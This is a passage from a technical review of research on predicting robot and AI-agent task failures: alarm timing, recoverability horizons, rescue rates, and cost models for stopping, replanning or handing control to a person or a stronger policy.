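They replay each failed attempt with an emergency stop at different moments, and use binary search to find the last stop that works. Suppose the object falls at step 64. A stop at step 32 saves it, so the search tries step 48. That stop fails, so the search goes back to step 40, which works. Step 44 then fails, step 42 works and step 43 fails. After six replays, the search has found that the last useful stop is at step 42. A simulator can do this automatically. On the real robot, people had to reset the scene and repeat the motion for every test.

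The results become training labels. The risk label rises along a smooth curve, reaching 0.5 at the last useful stop and 1 when the object falls. Training combines two losses, one for how far the predictor's estimate is from this curve and one for whether the last useful stop has passed. The predictor raises an alarm when its estimate reaches 0.5. Its inputs are five recent frames from each of two cameras, the movement of the object relative to the tray, the joint readings, and its own previous risk estimates.

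The smooth curve was essential. When Shangguan and colleagues replaced it with labels that jump at the deadline, the predictor caught every failure, but only 31 percent of its alarms were correct. The curve's intermediate values evidently helped the network learn how an attempt approaches the deadline, even though they don't correspond to anything measured.

The data consist of 5,775 simulated attempts (539 with boxes and 5,236 with everyday objects) and 254 real attempts with five kinds of box. About a tenth of each set served as test data. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes before the last useful stop. A later alarm counts as a false positive, even though the attempt fails. Late alarms therefore lower precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but not recall, which here falls only when a failure triggers no alarm.

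Shangguan and colleagues compared three versions of their predictor with ten variants of FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' framework that learns only from successes. The last column is the average time of a correct alarm divided by the time of the last useful stop.

| Predictor | Data | Precision | Recall | Alarm time / deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREFAIL | Simulated | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92–0.96 |
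| FAIL-Detect | Simulated | 0.37–0.39 | 1.00 | 0.08–0.27 |
| PREFAIL | Real | 0.90–0.94 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.91–0.93 |
| FAIL-Detect | Real | 0.48–0.51 | 1.00 | 0.20–0.30 |

PREFAIL's lowest precision in simulation was 0.967, so at most about 3 percent of its alarms were late or needless. The FAIL-Detect variants flagged essentially every attempt, usually soon after it began, so their alarms didn't help identify which attempts would fail.

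The comparison doesn't show that PREFAIL's design is better, because only PREFAIL was trained on the stopping-time labels, and FAIL-Detect was trained without any failures. FAIL-Detect's conformal threshold should flag few successful attempts if they resemble the successes used for calibration. It flagged all of them, so its calibration probably didn't cover the test conditions. A threshold suited to fast motion might have narrowed the gap.

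The measure in the last column suits an automatic brake better than a request for human control. Shangguan and colleagues treat 1 as the ideal because an alarm at the last possible moment interrupts the work least. In one of their real examples, the object would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to last 1.2 seconds. The deadline for a useful stop was earlier than that, so an alarm at 93 percent of the deadline would leave less than 0.06 seconds, or about two camera frames. No person could take control in that time, or even within the whole movement.

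In that example, the robot slowed down as the predicted risk rose, without waiting for an alarm, and finished safely in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly throughout would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. For tasks this fast, the predictor's score is more useful for adjusting the robot's speed than for requesting human control.

### Restarting failed attempts from saved states

An emergency stop is simple to test because it either prevents a fall or doesn't. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a robot can still complete its task after an intervention. The researchers ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) and π0.5, in simulation. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks to make them harder.

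The software saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted attempts from these saved states 128,340 times. In some restarts, the policy continued from the saved state. In others, a fixed script first froze the arm, opened the gripper near the table if its last recorded command met a set condition, and drew the arm back before letting the policy try again. The script took 20 or 30 steps. Every restart kept the original limit of 220 steps, so a restart from step 100 had 120 steps left.

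OpenVLA-OFT always outputs the same actions in the same situation, so an exact restart would repeat the failure. The software therefore added small random disturbances to the arm's movements. It made four restarts from each state it tested, and up to 16 where the result was close.

The recoverability horizon in RESCUE is the last saved state from which the chosen intervention succeeds with a probability of at least 0.5. Four restarts give only a rough estimate of that probability, so RESCUE uses a deliberately low one, the lower quartile of the plausible values given the results. This requires at least three successes in four restarts, or ten in 16. If no state qualifies, the attempt has no horizon. To check the method, RESCUE repeated the measurement on 20 failures with 32 restarts from every state. The extra restarts did not change whether any of the 20 had a horizon.

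The first two rows below show the main tests. In the last two, the researchers weakened the policy with random disturbances during the original attempts as well.

| Policy and test | Failures | Recoverable if the policy continues | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate disturbance | 51 | 50 | 43 |
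| OpenVLA-OFT, strong disturbance | 87 | 51 | 41 |

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the script raised the number of failures with a recoverable moment from 14 to 33. In the 13 failures that were recoverable with both interventions, it moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps. But 32 of the 66 failures had no recoverable moment with either intervention, even at the beginning. An earlier alarm would not have helped in those 32 unless it triggered a different kind of help.

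The script made things worse for the weakened policies. It uses up time and may drop an object the robot was holding properly, which probably does more harm when the policy could have recovered alone. A robot can therefore fail a recoverable attempt by responding wrongly to a correct alarm.

Horizons often came early. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median horizon was step 44 of 220 if the policy continued and step 64 with the script. When the policy continued, the horizon typically came 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before it dropped the object, in the attempts where these events occurred. So a predictor that recognised the drop itself would usually be too late.

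The time limit accounts for some of this. In a separate test with π0.5, each restart got a fresh time allowance instead of the time remaining. The horizon moved later by a median of 30 steps, and 29 of the 55 failures switched between recoverable and unrecoverable. That test used data from before the team corrected a simulation error, so the exact figures may be off. But a deadline set by a benchmark's time limit may have little to do with whether a person could still finish the job.

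*RESETTLE* (2026) documents two ways recovery can come too late when a robot triggers it without human help. In one example, a bowl hits a drawer and falls before the intervention. In another, the robot begins to recover from a failed grasp but reaches its action limit before it finishes. More time might help in the second case but not in the first.

RESCUE also found that, with the script, the estimated chance of success fell and later rose again in 8 of the 20 failures measured with 32 restarts. PREFAIL's binary search assumes that this never happens. If a stop fails at step 48, PREFAIL doesn't test any later step, although a stop at step 55 might work if the tray is moving more slowly by then. Some of its labels may therefore come before the last moment when a stop would have worked. Shangguan and colleagues don't report checking for this by testing every step.

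### Are the alarms late?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared these horizons with the alarms of several predictors. One counts the steps since the gripper last moved appreciably, another measures how jerky the commands are, and a third measures how much π0.5's sampled actions differ from one another. Two others are networks modelled on SAFE that take OpenVLA-OFT's internal features as input. When the policy simply continued, every predictor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon.

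Random alarms were late in about 73 percent of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures because the last recoverable moment tends to come early. If it is step 60 of 220, for example, a randomly chosen moment has a 73 percent chance of falling after it. On LIBERO-Plus, the timing of the SAFE-style predictors was within the range expected of random alarms. The sample is small, with only 14 recoverable failures for OpenVLA-OFT when the policy continues, so these predictors may be somewhat better or worse than random.

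This horizon is also a problematic deadline for human help. Before it, the policy still has at least an even chance of succeeding alone, so a request may be premature. The ideal alarm comes after the horizon, when the robot probably needs help, but while a person can still provide it.

The horizon with the script is more relevant, because it reflects an actual intervention. Here, too, some alarms look late. The predictor that counts steps without movement raised its alarms in OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO-Plus failures at step 133 on average, while the script's median horizon was step 64. This predictor needs the robot to be stuck for some time before it can react. (Being in time is also not enough to make an alarm worth acting on, as RESCUE's separate analysis of costs shows.)

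In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) report a more encouraging result for OpenVLA. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activations and tested them on 95 attempts at long LIBERO tasks. They also restarted the policy from saved states, but set the point of no return at the moment after which its estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10 percent. This threshold is lower than RESCUE's 50 percent, so it tends to give a later deadline.

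| Alarm threshold | Failures flagged in time | Successes with a false alarm | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

Rogers and colleagues don't compare these alarms with random ones, but a robot that raised an alarm at the first step of randomly chosen attempts would flag the same share of failures as of successes, all as early as possible. At each threshold in the table, the classifier flagged a clearly larger share of failures in time than of successes, so its alarms do help predict which attempts will fail. However, flagging 88 percent of failures in time means interrupting 64 percent of successes, and flagging 55 percent still means interrupting a quarter of them.

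At 20 steps a second, the median warning times in the table would be 3.5 to 9.5 seconds, about the same range as the handover delays measured in the bolting trials. Warning times are shortest where false alarms are few.

An alarm can also come with most of the permitted time left and still be too late for recovery. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a robot that retreats and tries again after an alarm. Over 30,000 simulated attempts with three policies, only 29 failures occurred without an alarm. The first alarm came on average 11 to 22 percent of the way through the permitted time, depending on the policy and tasks. But the object may already be out of reach by then. In RESCUE's main OpenVLA-OFT test, the median horizon for a policy that continued fell within the same range, at 20 percent of the way through.

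### How timeouts inflate AUROC

Timing also affects AUROC, because in many simulated tests the length of an attempt reveals its outcome. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all attempts at a task to the same length when they tested SAFE. In RESCUE, all 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit while successes ended earlier, so a "predictor" that only counted the steps so far had an AUROC of 1.000 on every test split.

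Longer failures can raise a predictor's AUROC even if it doesn't count steps. Evaluations often use the highest score in each attempt, and a longer attempt has more chances to produce a high score. Suppose the scores are independent random numbers, failures last 220 steps and successes last 97, the median for OpenVLA-OFT. In a pair of one failure and one success, the highest of the 317 scores is equally likely to occur at any step, so it falls in the failure with probability 220/317, or 0.69. The random scores therefore have an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.5.

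The effect is stronger for scores that grow as a robot stands still. The rule in RESCUE that counts steps since the gripper last moved had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole attempts. This fell to 0.637 when the researchers considered only an early part of each attempt, with the cut-off set separately for each task. Some of this drop is expected, because a robot may not yet be in trouble that early. But the higher figure mostly reflects the period after successful attempts have ended, and a robot that can still benefit from help needs a predictor that works before then.

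Rogers and colleagues avoided this by measuring AUROC only before the point of no return, where it was 0.71, compared with 0.81 over all steps of the held-out attempts. The lower figure is more relevant for a robot that has to request help in time.

### Does a timely alarm lead to a rescue?

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms together with the repair that follows them. The policy controls a simulated mobile robot in a kitchen, using five-second plans of 50 actions each. Without an alarm, it receives no new camera images until a plan ends, even if an object slips from the gripper early on. A world model predicts what the cameras should show if the actions are working. When the actual images differ too much from the prediction, the predictor raises an alarm and the policy replaces the rest of its plan.

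Computing the new plan takes about three steps, or 0.3 seconds, during which the robot continues with the old one. The paper defines the irreversibility time as the earliest moment after which none of the repairs tested can restore success. An alarm is timely if it comes after the disturbance becomes visible and the new plan can start before the irreversibility time. This definition accounts for the replanning delay, which a simple comparison of alarms with failures would leave out.

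Liu and colleagues pushed the robot or objects, shifted the robot's joints, or moved objects in 1,080 attempts. With the threshold set to interrupt about 5 percent of undisturbed successes, the alarm came in time for 77.9 percent of the failures. This fell to 48.6 percent when the world model couldn't take the robot's actions into account, which supports Zhang and colleagues' case for Foresight.

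Repairs rescued far fewer attempts than the alarms flagged. A single repair saved 16.9 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have failed and ruined 2.8 percent of those that would have succeeded. The full system rescued 21.6 percent of failures that arose without deliberate disturbances, compared with 12.3 percent for a robot that replanned at regular intervals. A timely alarm only means that some repair could still have worked at that point or later. The actual repair comes from the same policy that got into trouble, and that policy may repeat its mistake.

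The paper's figures also make it unclear how it measured timeliness. An alarm can be timely only if a repair is still possible, so the share of failures with a timely alarm shouldn't exceed the share that were recoverable. For heavy disturbances, the paper reports 82.0 percent timely alarms but a "recoverable fraction" of 42.1 percent. It doesn't define the second figure, which may refer to a different set of attempts or a later moment. Until that is clear, the rescue rates are better evidence of what the alarms achieved.

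The effect of delay is easier to interpret, because Liu and colleagues restarted the same attempts from the moment of the alarm and changed only how long the new plan took to start:

| Delay before the new plan starts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| 0.1 s | 53.2% |
| 0.3 s | 47.6% |
| 0.5 s | 42.0% |
| 1.0 s | 31.4% |

A robot that ignored the alarm and waited for its next scheduled plan succeeded 34.0 percent of the time, so acting on the alarm after a one-second delay was no better than ignoring it. In this test the robot kept following its old plan during the delay, and a later response also left less of that plan to replace. The success rate might fall much less if the robot stopped while it waited.

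The typical timely alarm came about 1.6 seconds before the irreversibility time, which left 1.3 seconds after the repair delay. The fastest handover in the bolting trials took longer than that, at 3 seconds. A person might still take over in time, because the irreversibility time applies only to the repairs that Liu and colleagues tested. For example, someone who can pick a dropped cup off the floor can still fix the failure when it is too late for a policy that can only revise its next few seconds of movement.

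Liu and colleagues also had annotators examine 140 failures that the system did not prevent. In 31 percent, the alarm never came or came too late to replace a useful part of the plan. In another 24 percent, recovery had become physically impossible before the new plan could start. In 14 percent, the policy couldn't correct the mistake even after a correct alarm. Earlier alarms might help with the first two groups, but the third would need a more capable helper.

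### Alarms compared with human judgement

Researchers can also compare each alarm with the moment an observer thinks the attempt went wrong. This requires no restarts, so it also works on real robots, but it doesn't establish which attempts a person could have rescued.

Park and colleagues compared the timing of alarms with the moments GPT-5.2 had marked as irreversible failure in their LIBERO videos. On average, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came slightly before these marks. The average alarm from SAFE's MLP came after the marks in three of four settings, and with OpenVLA on new tasks it was late by 27 percent of the attempt's length, or about 135 steps in a 500-step attempt. These averages cover only the failures that each predictor detected, so a predictor that missed the hardest ones isn't penalised for them. An average slightly before the mark can also include many late alarms balanced by very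 early ones.

Sa and colleagues compared ValueFormer's alarms on a sandwich-making robot with the moments at which operators took over. Adding labels from earlier takeovers doubled the alarms' median lead over the operators from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. The alarms still came several seconds after the actual mistake, a lag that Sa and colleagues put at roughly half of the eight-second history the network uses, but the operators took even longer to intervene.

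A warning 2.4 seconds earlier helps an operator who is already watching. An operator who is doing something else only starts to take over at the alarm, so the robot would have been in trouble for several seconds before the alarm and would stay in trouble for several more before the person had control. Whether that matters depends on the mistake. A forgotten slice of lettuce, for example, can be added later, at least until the robot puts the bun on top.

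### What could a person have rescued?

The horizons in PREFAIL, RESCUE and CheckVLA apply to an emergency stop, to the policy with or without a short script, and to a revised plan, but not to a person taking over. Rogers and colleagues also tested only the policy. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, provides the first part of the missing evidence.

The failures came from π0.5 on simulated tasks such as placing books in a rack and mugs on plates. An annotator marked an interval around the start of each failure, with a target length of 10 to 40 frames (0.5 to 2 seconds). It ran from the first moment the failure might have started to one by which it had certainly happened. For each of 245 failures, the software picked ten random moments within this interval. A human operator then took control from the simulator states restored at those moments and had up to 90 seconds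 to complete the task.

The operator succeeded in 88.8 percent of attempts. Given repeated tries, the operator recovered from all ten starting points for 240 of the 245 failures. The failures included dropped objects, collisions and missed grasps, so not all were small errors. The median successful recovery took 15.9 seconds, and one in ten took more than 37 seconds.

When π0.5 restarted from the middle of the marked interval in other failures on the same kinds of task, it succeeded 22 percent of the time on the three easier levels and 8 percent on the two harder ones. It had 60 seconds instead of 90, but raising the limit to 90 seconds on the easier levels added just one percentage point. The operator's success rate stayed between 86 and 91 percent across difficulty levels. So when a failure begins, a person can usually rescue an attempt that the policy would probably lose.

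This doesn't establish the person's horizon, because Li and colleagues didn't test how much later the operator could have started. They chose the starting moments from the annotated intervals, not from a predictor's alarms. The only operator had also done all the annotation and therefore knew the tasks and their typical failures. Someone who answers a request from an unfamiliar scene might do worse.

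The simulator also paused until the operator was ready, which removed the handover delay. This resembles a robot that stops at the alarm and waits, except that the simulator also freezes falling objects. For slow tasks with stable objects, the result suggests that a person could rescue most attempts if the alarm came within a second or two of the first mistake and the robot then held still. If the robot keeps moving during the handover, the scene keeps changing for 3 to 10 seconds before the operator takes control, and the FailPoint-X data don't cover that situation.

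According to Li and colleagues, a related system called Kintsugi-VLA estimates from which states along a failed attempt an expert could still recover, but its expert is a program that has information a person watching the cameras wouldn't have. As a next step, Li and colleagues propose restarting from several moments along each failure. They note that this would need no new human takeovers, so it would show how far into a failure policies can still recover, but not how far people can. Measuring that for people would require operators to take over progressively later in the same failures, ideally after an alarm that interrupts other work.

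## Is it worth acting on the alarm?

A correct and timely alarm can still lead to a worse outcome than no alarm. The response may interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded, or the help may be ineffective. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects on language-model agents that answered questions or did household tasks in a text simulation. A small critic model monitored each agent. In one version of the experiment, the system undid the agent's last action whenever the critic predicted failure, and let the agent try again.

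The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. But on question answering, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64 to 38 percent when it used the critic. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70 percent.

Suppose a share p of attempts would fail without help. The intervention rescues a share r of these and ruins a share u of the attempts that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

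p · r − (1 − p) · u,

which is positive only if p > u / (r + u). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, the agent failed 89 percent of the time. The interventions rescued about 12 percent of its failures and ruined about 56 percent of its successes, so they would help only if more than 82 percent of attempts failed. The agent's failure rate was just above that, and the formula predicts a gain of almost 5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

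### The price of stopping and restarting

A robot can also respond to an alarm by abandoning the attempt and starting again. In RESCUE, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms are acceptable with this response. They measure every penalty in resets, where one reset returns the scene to its starting state. They count the time taken by a successful attempt of median length as a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, that attempt takes 97 steps, so each step counts as c = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 resets.

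Stopping a failing attempt early saves only time, because the robot would have needed a reset anyway. If failures normally end at step T_f and the alarm comes at step t_d, the saving is

c · (T_f − t_d).

A false alarm costs much more. The robot pays for a reset and then for completing the task all over again, which costs C on average, including any further failures. It saves only the steps left in the interrupted attempt. If that attempt would have succeeded at step T_s and the alarm came at step t_fa, the net cost is

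1 + C − c · (T_s − t_fa).

Let a be the share of failures that trigger an alarm and f the share of successes that trigger a false one. Savings and costs balance when

p · a · c · (T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) · f · [1 + C − c · (T_s − t_fa)].

Solving for f gives the highest false-alarm rate at which alarms are still worth acting on. The published inputs below are for the predictor that counts steps since the gripper last moved appreciably. Its threshold was meant to give false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts.

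| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail (p) | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures with an alarm (a) | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Step at which failures end (T_f) | 220 | 220 |
| Average alarm step in failures (t_d) | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Average step of a false alarm (t_fa) | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Average length of those successes if left alone (T_s) | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Cost per completed task without alarms (C) | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
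| Affordable false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a failure saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets, while a false alarm adds 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct alarms. In 100 attempts, the predictor catches about 12.1 of the 13.7 failures and saves 1.08 resets. That offsets 0.87 false alarms among the 86.3 successes, which is the 1.01 percent in the table.

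At the actual rate of 7.25 percent, there are 6.3 false alarms, which add 7.8 resets. The net increase is 6.7 resets per 100 attempts. About 80 of these attempts now succeed, so the increase is 0.084 resets per completed task, close to the 0.0835 that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found by adding up the resets for individual attempts. Acting on the alarms raises the number of resets per completed task by 28 percent.

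Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would save 220 steps, or 0.227 resets, per failure. Acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.8 to 3.3 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's successful attempts and 2.0 to 2.4 percent of π0.5's. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms come and how long the interrupted attempts would have taken.

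These limits are so low because every failure in RESCUE is a harmless timeout. If each failure also did damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, and stopping at the alarm prevented that damage, then by the same calculation the OpenVLA-OFT alarms would roughly break even at their actual false-alarm rate. Changing the value assigned to time makes less difference. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried values from half to five times the original, and acting on the alarms produced a net loss at all of them.

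### Which predictors paid for themselves?

None of the predictors in RESCUE clearly reduced resets per completed task for either policy on LIBERO-Plus. One of the SAFE-style networks did especially badly with OpenVLA-OFT. Its threshold should have produced false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts, but they averaged 26.5 percent over three training runs, and acting on its alarms added about 0.50 resets per completed task. The test tasks were new to the network, which probably explains part of the excess, since SAFE's own thresholds were also unreliable on new tasks. A predictor based on disagreement among π0.5's sampled actions raised false alarms in only 2.3 percent of successes, but acting on its alarms still added an estimated 0.02 resets per task because it didn't catch every failure immediately.

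Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of the usual measures of accuracy and timing to 15 combinations of predictor and test set. The predictors beat the reference level in 61 of the 75 comparisons, but in none of the 15 combinations was acting on the alarms clearly better than ignoring them.

Choosing the threshold to minimise cost didn't solve the problem either. In five of eight cases, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation data was so high that the predictor raised no alarms in the test. Stopping OpenVLA-OFT's attempts at step 168, without using any sensors, had about the same cost as never stopping them.

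When an alarm triggered RESCUE's scripted recovery, a gentler response than a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, on LIBERO-Plus no predictor clearly did better than leaving the robot alone.

Acting on alarms did help in some tests where the policy failed often. When random disturbances weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the SAFE-style predictors helped in three of six held-out evaluations. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a test where 34 percent of attempts failed. Frequent failures give the predictor more chances to save time, but they also make a false alarm more harmful, because the replacement attempt may fail too. At a failure rate of 58 percent, about four times that in the main OpenVLA-OFT test, a detector that caught every failure would therefore be worth using only if it raised false alarms in less than about 10 percent of successes.

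### When the helper is another machine

A robot can also keep the attempt going by handing control to a stronger policy rather than a person. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this in simulation with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. A small network estimates the risk of failure from SmolVLA's internal activations. When the risk crosses a threshold, π0.5, a model about nine times as large, takes over for at least 30 steps.

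SmolVLA alone failed in 646 of 700 attempts on LIBERO tasks. From the same starting conditions, AEGIS succeeded in 65 of those 646. Chen compared it with two controls that also brought in π0.5 but ignored the risk estimate. One used π0.5 for the same number of steps, at similar stages of the attempt. The other called it at random moments, at the same average rate.

| Response | SmolVLA's failures recovered | SmolVLA's 54 successes ruined |
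|---|---|---|
| π0.5 takes over at an alarm (AEGIS) | 10.1% | 10 |
| π0.5 takes over for the same number of steps, without alarms | 4.6% | 17 |
| π0.5 takes over at random moments | 5.1% | 10 |
| SmolVLA goes back to a checkpoint and tries again | 15.5% | – |
| π0.5 controls the whole attempt | 31.9% | – |

The alarms roughly doubled the number of recoveries compared with badly timed help. The true advantage may be smaller, because the simulator can give different results on different computers. Chen had repeated runs for 212 of the 700 starting conditions. When the analysis drew at random from these runs, AEGIS always beat both controls, but its typical lead fell from about 5 percentage points to between 2 and 3.

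More surprisingly, SmolVLA recovered more failures by going back and trying again than by calling π0.5. According to Chen's discussion, the rollback version used a strong policy, but the methods section describes a retry by the same weak one. If the methods section is right, where a policy starts may matter more than how skilled it is. But a real robot can't always go back, for example after an object has rolled off the table.

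AEGIS used π0.5 for only 38 percent of steps, so it needs less computation than running π0.5 throughout. But it completed 15.6 percent of all attempts, compared with 36.0 percent for π0.5 alone. An operator who has enough computing power to run the larger model all the time has little reason to wait for an alarm before using it.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, used a general-purpose AI model as the helper. In their system, RoboHarness-Zero, GPT-6 Astra watches a robot policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, through the robot's cameras. If the robot makes no verified progress for 120 steps, the system raises an alert, and GPT-6 Astra can reword the instruction. After two failed physical attempts at the same step, such as two missed grasps, GPT-6 Astra can take over the arm for a limited time by writing short programs.

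In 200 simulated kitchen scenes, this raised the number of successes from 115 to 141. With the system, 37 of the 85 failures became successes and 11 of the 115 successes became failures. Some of these changes are variation between runs. When Shen and colleagues repeated the original instruction at regular intervals, without GPT-6 Astra, 17 of the failures became successes and 19 of the successes became failures.

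Of the 48 scenes that the robot couldn't complete with or without the system, 46 failed despite an intervention. In a separate check of 35 failed attempts at individual skills, with a different AI model as supervisor, the robot completed 11 after the intervention and left 22 unfinished, while two were unclear. Typical problems, which better alarms would not fix, were that the corrective grasp missed or that the policy couldn't find the object after getting control back.

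The formula that Vasudev and colleagues used for software agents allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Failures rescued | Successes ruined | Failure rate needed to break even | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues, household pilot | 12% | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Chen | 10% | 19% | 65% | 92% |
| Shen and colleagues | 44% | 10% | 18% | 43% |

All three systems gained successes, but Chen's did so only because SmolVLA fails so often. With the same rates of rescue and ruin, AEGIS would worsen a policy that failed in half of its attempts. The rates would probably change with a better policy, so these thresholds are only a guide. Shen and colleagues make the same point about strong policies. If a policy succeeds 95 percent of the time, their system would have to preserve about 98 percent of those successes to break even.

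Liu and colleagues measured the effect of replanning's timing alone in CheckVLA, where the policy itself revises its plan. Replanning at regular intervals gave an average success rate of 27.6 percent. Replanning at alarms raised this to 31.5 percent, with almost the same number of calls to the policy per attempt.

### When the helper is a person

When a person takes over, the robot keeps the progress it has made, so a false alarm usually takes some of the person's time but doesn't ruin the attempt. People are also better at rescuing failures than the machines above. The operator in FailPoint-X, who could start while the simulator was paused, succeeded in 88.8 percent of takeovers. If such a person ruined 2 percent of the attempts that were going well, asking for help would lead to more successes as long as more than about 2 percent of attempts would otherwise fail.

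So the main cost is usually the person's time, which a count of successes leaves out. A simple rule includes it. The robot should request help if

(q − q_h) · F > A,

where q is the chance of failure if the robot continues alone, q_h the chance of failure if the person takes over, F the cost of a failure and A the cost of a takeover. Like LazyDAgger's measure of burden, A includes both switching and steering.

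Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failed ring attempt takes 10 minutes to clean up and a takeover takes 2 minutes. A request is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 20 percentage points. If the ring is tilted above the peg, the risk of failure might be 40 percent alone and 5 percent with help. Asking saves 3.5 minutes of cleanup on average and takes 2, so the robot should ask. If the ring is bent, the risk might be 98 percent alone and 95 percent with help. Asking saves only 0.3 minutes of cleanup, so the robot shouldn't ask, even though the risk is much higher. A robot that asks whenever its predicted risk of task failure exceeds a single threshold can't make both decisions correctly.

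The chance of failure with help, q_h, must be estimated for the moment the person takes control, so that it accounts for the handover delay. If the ring slips further during the handover and q_h rises from 5 to 25 percent, the request saves only 1.5 minutes and is no longer worth making.

The rule can also help choose a threshold. The next table uses the invented counts from the beginning of the report, where 20 of 100 ring attempts fail if the robot gets no help. The entries show the total time lost, in minutes, if a takeover takes 2 minutes, rescues 80 percent of failing attempts and never ruins a successful one.

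| Threshold (illustration) | A failure costs 3 minutes | A failure costs 10 minutes | A failure costs 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | 60 | 200 | 1,200 |
| High | 61 | 156 | 836 |
| Middle | 70 | 126 | 526 |
| Low | 101 | 140 | 420 |

With the middle threshold, for example, the 23 requests take 46 minutes. The robot still fails 8 times, 5 times without an alarm and 3 times despite help, which wastes another 80 minutes if each failure wastes 10. It is best to make no requests when a failure wastes little time, to use the middle threshold when it wastes 10 minutes, and to use the low threshold when it wastes an hour.

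By the same numbers, a human takeover can still save time with far more false alarms than a restart can. At the middle threshold, each of the 15 correct alarms saves 8 minutes on average and takes 2, for a total net gain of 90 minutes. It would take 45 false alarms among the 80 successes, or 56 percent, to cancel that gain, compared with about 1 percent for the OpenVLA-OFT restarts. If a failure wastes only 3 minutes, the net gain falls to 6 minutes, and 3 false alarms cancel it.

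The rule treats every takeover as equally burdensome, but the tenth interruption in an hour is probably worse than the first. People may also start to ignore a robot that asks too often, which makes even its correct alarms less useful. During training, though, the corrections people provide when they take over can justify extra requests.

### Learning when help is useful

To apply this rule, a robot needs to estimate what help would achieve as well as the risk of continuing alone. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for software agents. They replayed each agent's run up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert program, and quitting to see the outcome of each option from the same situation.

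They then trained the same type of predictor on different labels, kept everything else the same, and measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen option turned out than the best one available. On simulated household tasks, regret was 0.513 when the label was whether the agent would fail, and 0.094 when the label was the value of handing over.

A high risk of failure doesn't determine whether to hand over control or quit. Among situations with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent and quitting in 48 percent. Better calibration can't separate the two groups. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated another score, the agent's confidence, which reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change the regret.

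In a test on 300 new household tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a predictor trained on the results of handovers handed over in 35 percent of tasks and succeeded in 45 percent. A system triggered by failure risk handed over in 48 percent and succeeded in 37 percent. The two systems differed in their inputs as well as their training labels, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels alone. On two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer, learning the value of help made little difference.

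A team working with a real robot can't replay the same moment with and without help, so Jiang and colleagues train their Q-function for exploring robots on records of past interventions. The network sees the last 100 time steps of the robot's movement and progress, along with a map of nearby obstacles. Besides the values of asking and continuing, it learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after an intervention. These extra predictions help the network learn features that matter for the decision, but they don't trigger requests.

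The training also penalises high values for actions that are rare in the records, which makes the network less likely to overestimate untried actions. If the robot asks for help and nobody responds, the reward for the request is +1 if the robot stays stuck and −1 if it makes progress. The network can therefore use unanswered requests to learn something about what the robot can do alone.

The records are limited because people decided when to step in. In the study that supplied the data, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress. The records may therefore contain little evidence about help given before the trouble is obvious. Progress after an intervention also doesn't prove that the intervention caused it. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in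 simulation, with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions were useful, at least on average.

In simulation with novice operators, the robot explored 217 square metres with learned requests and 190 with the fixed rule based on time without movement or progress. It explored 205 with a simpler method, which requested help when predicted progress was low without help and high with it. With expert operators, it explored 232 with learned requests, 199 with the fixed rule and 219 with the simpler method.

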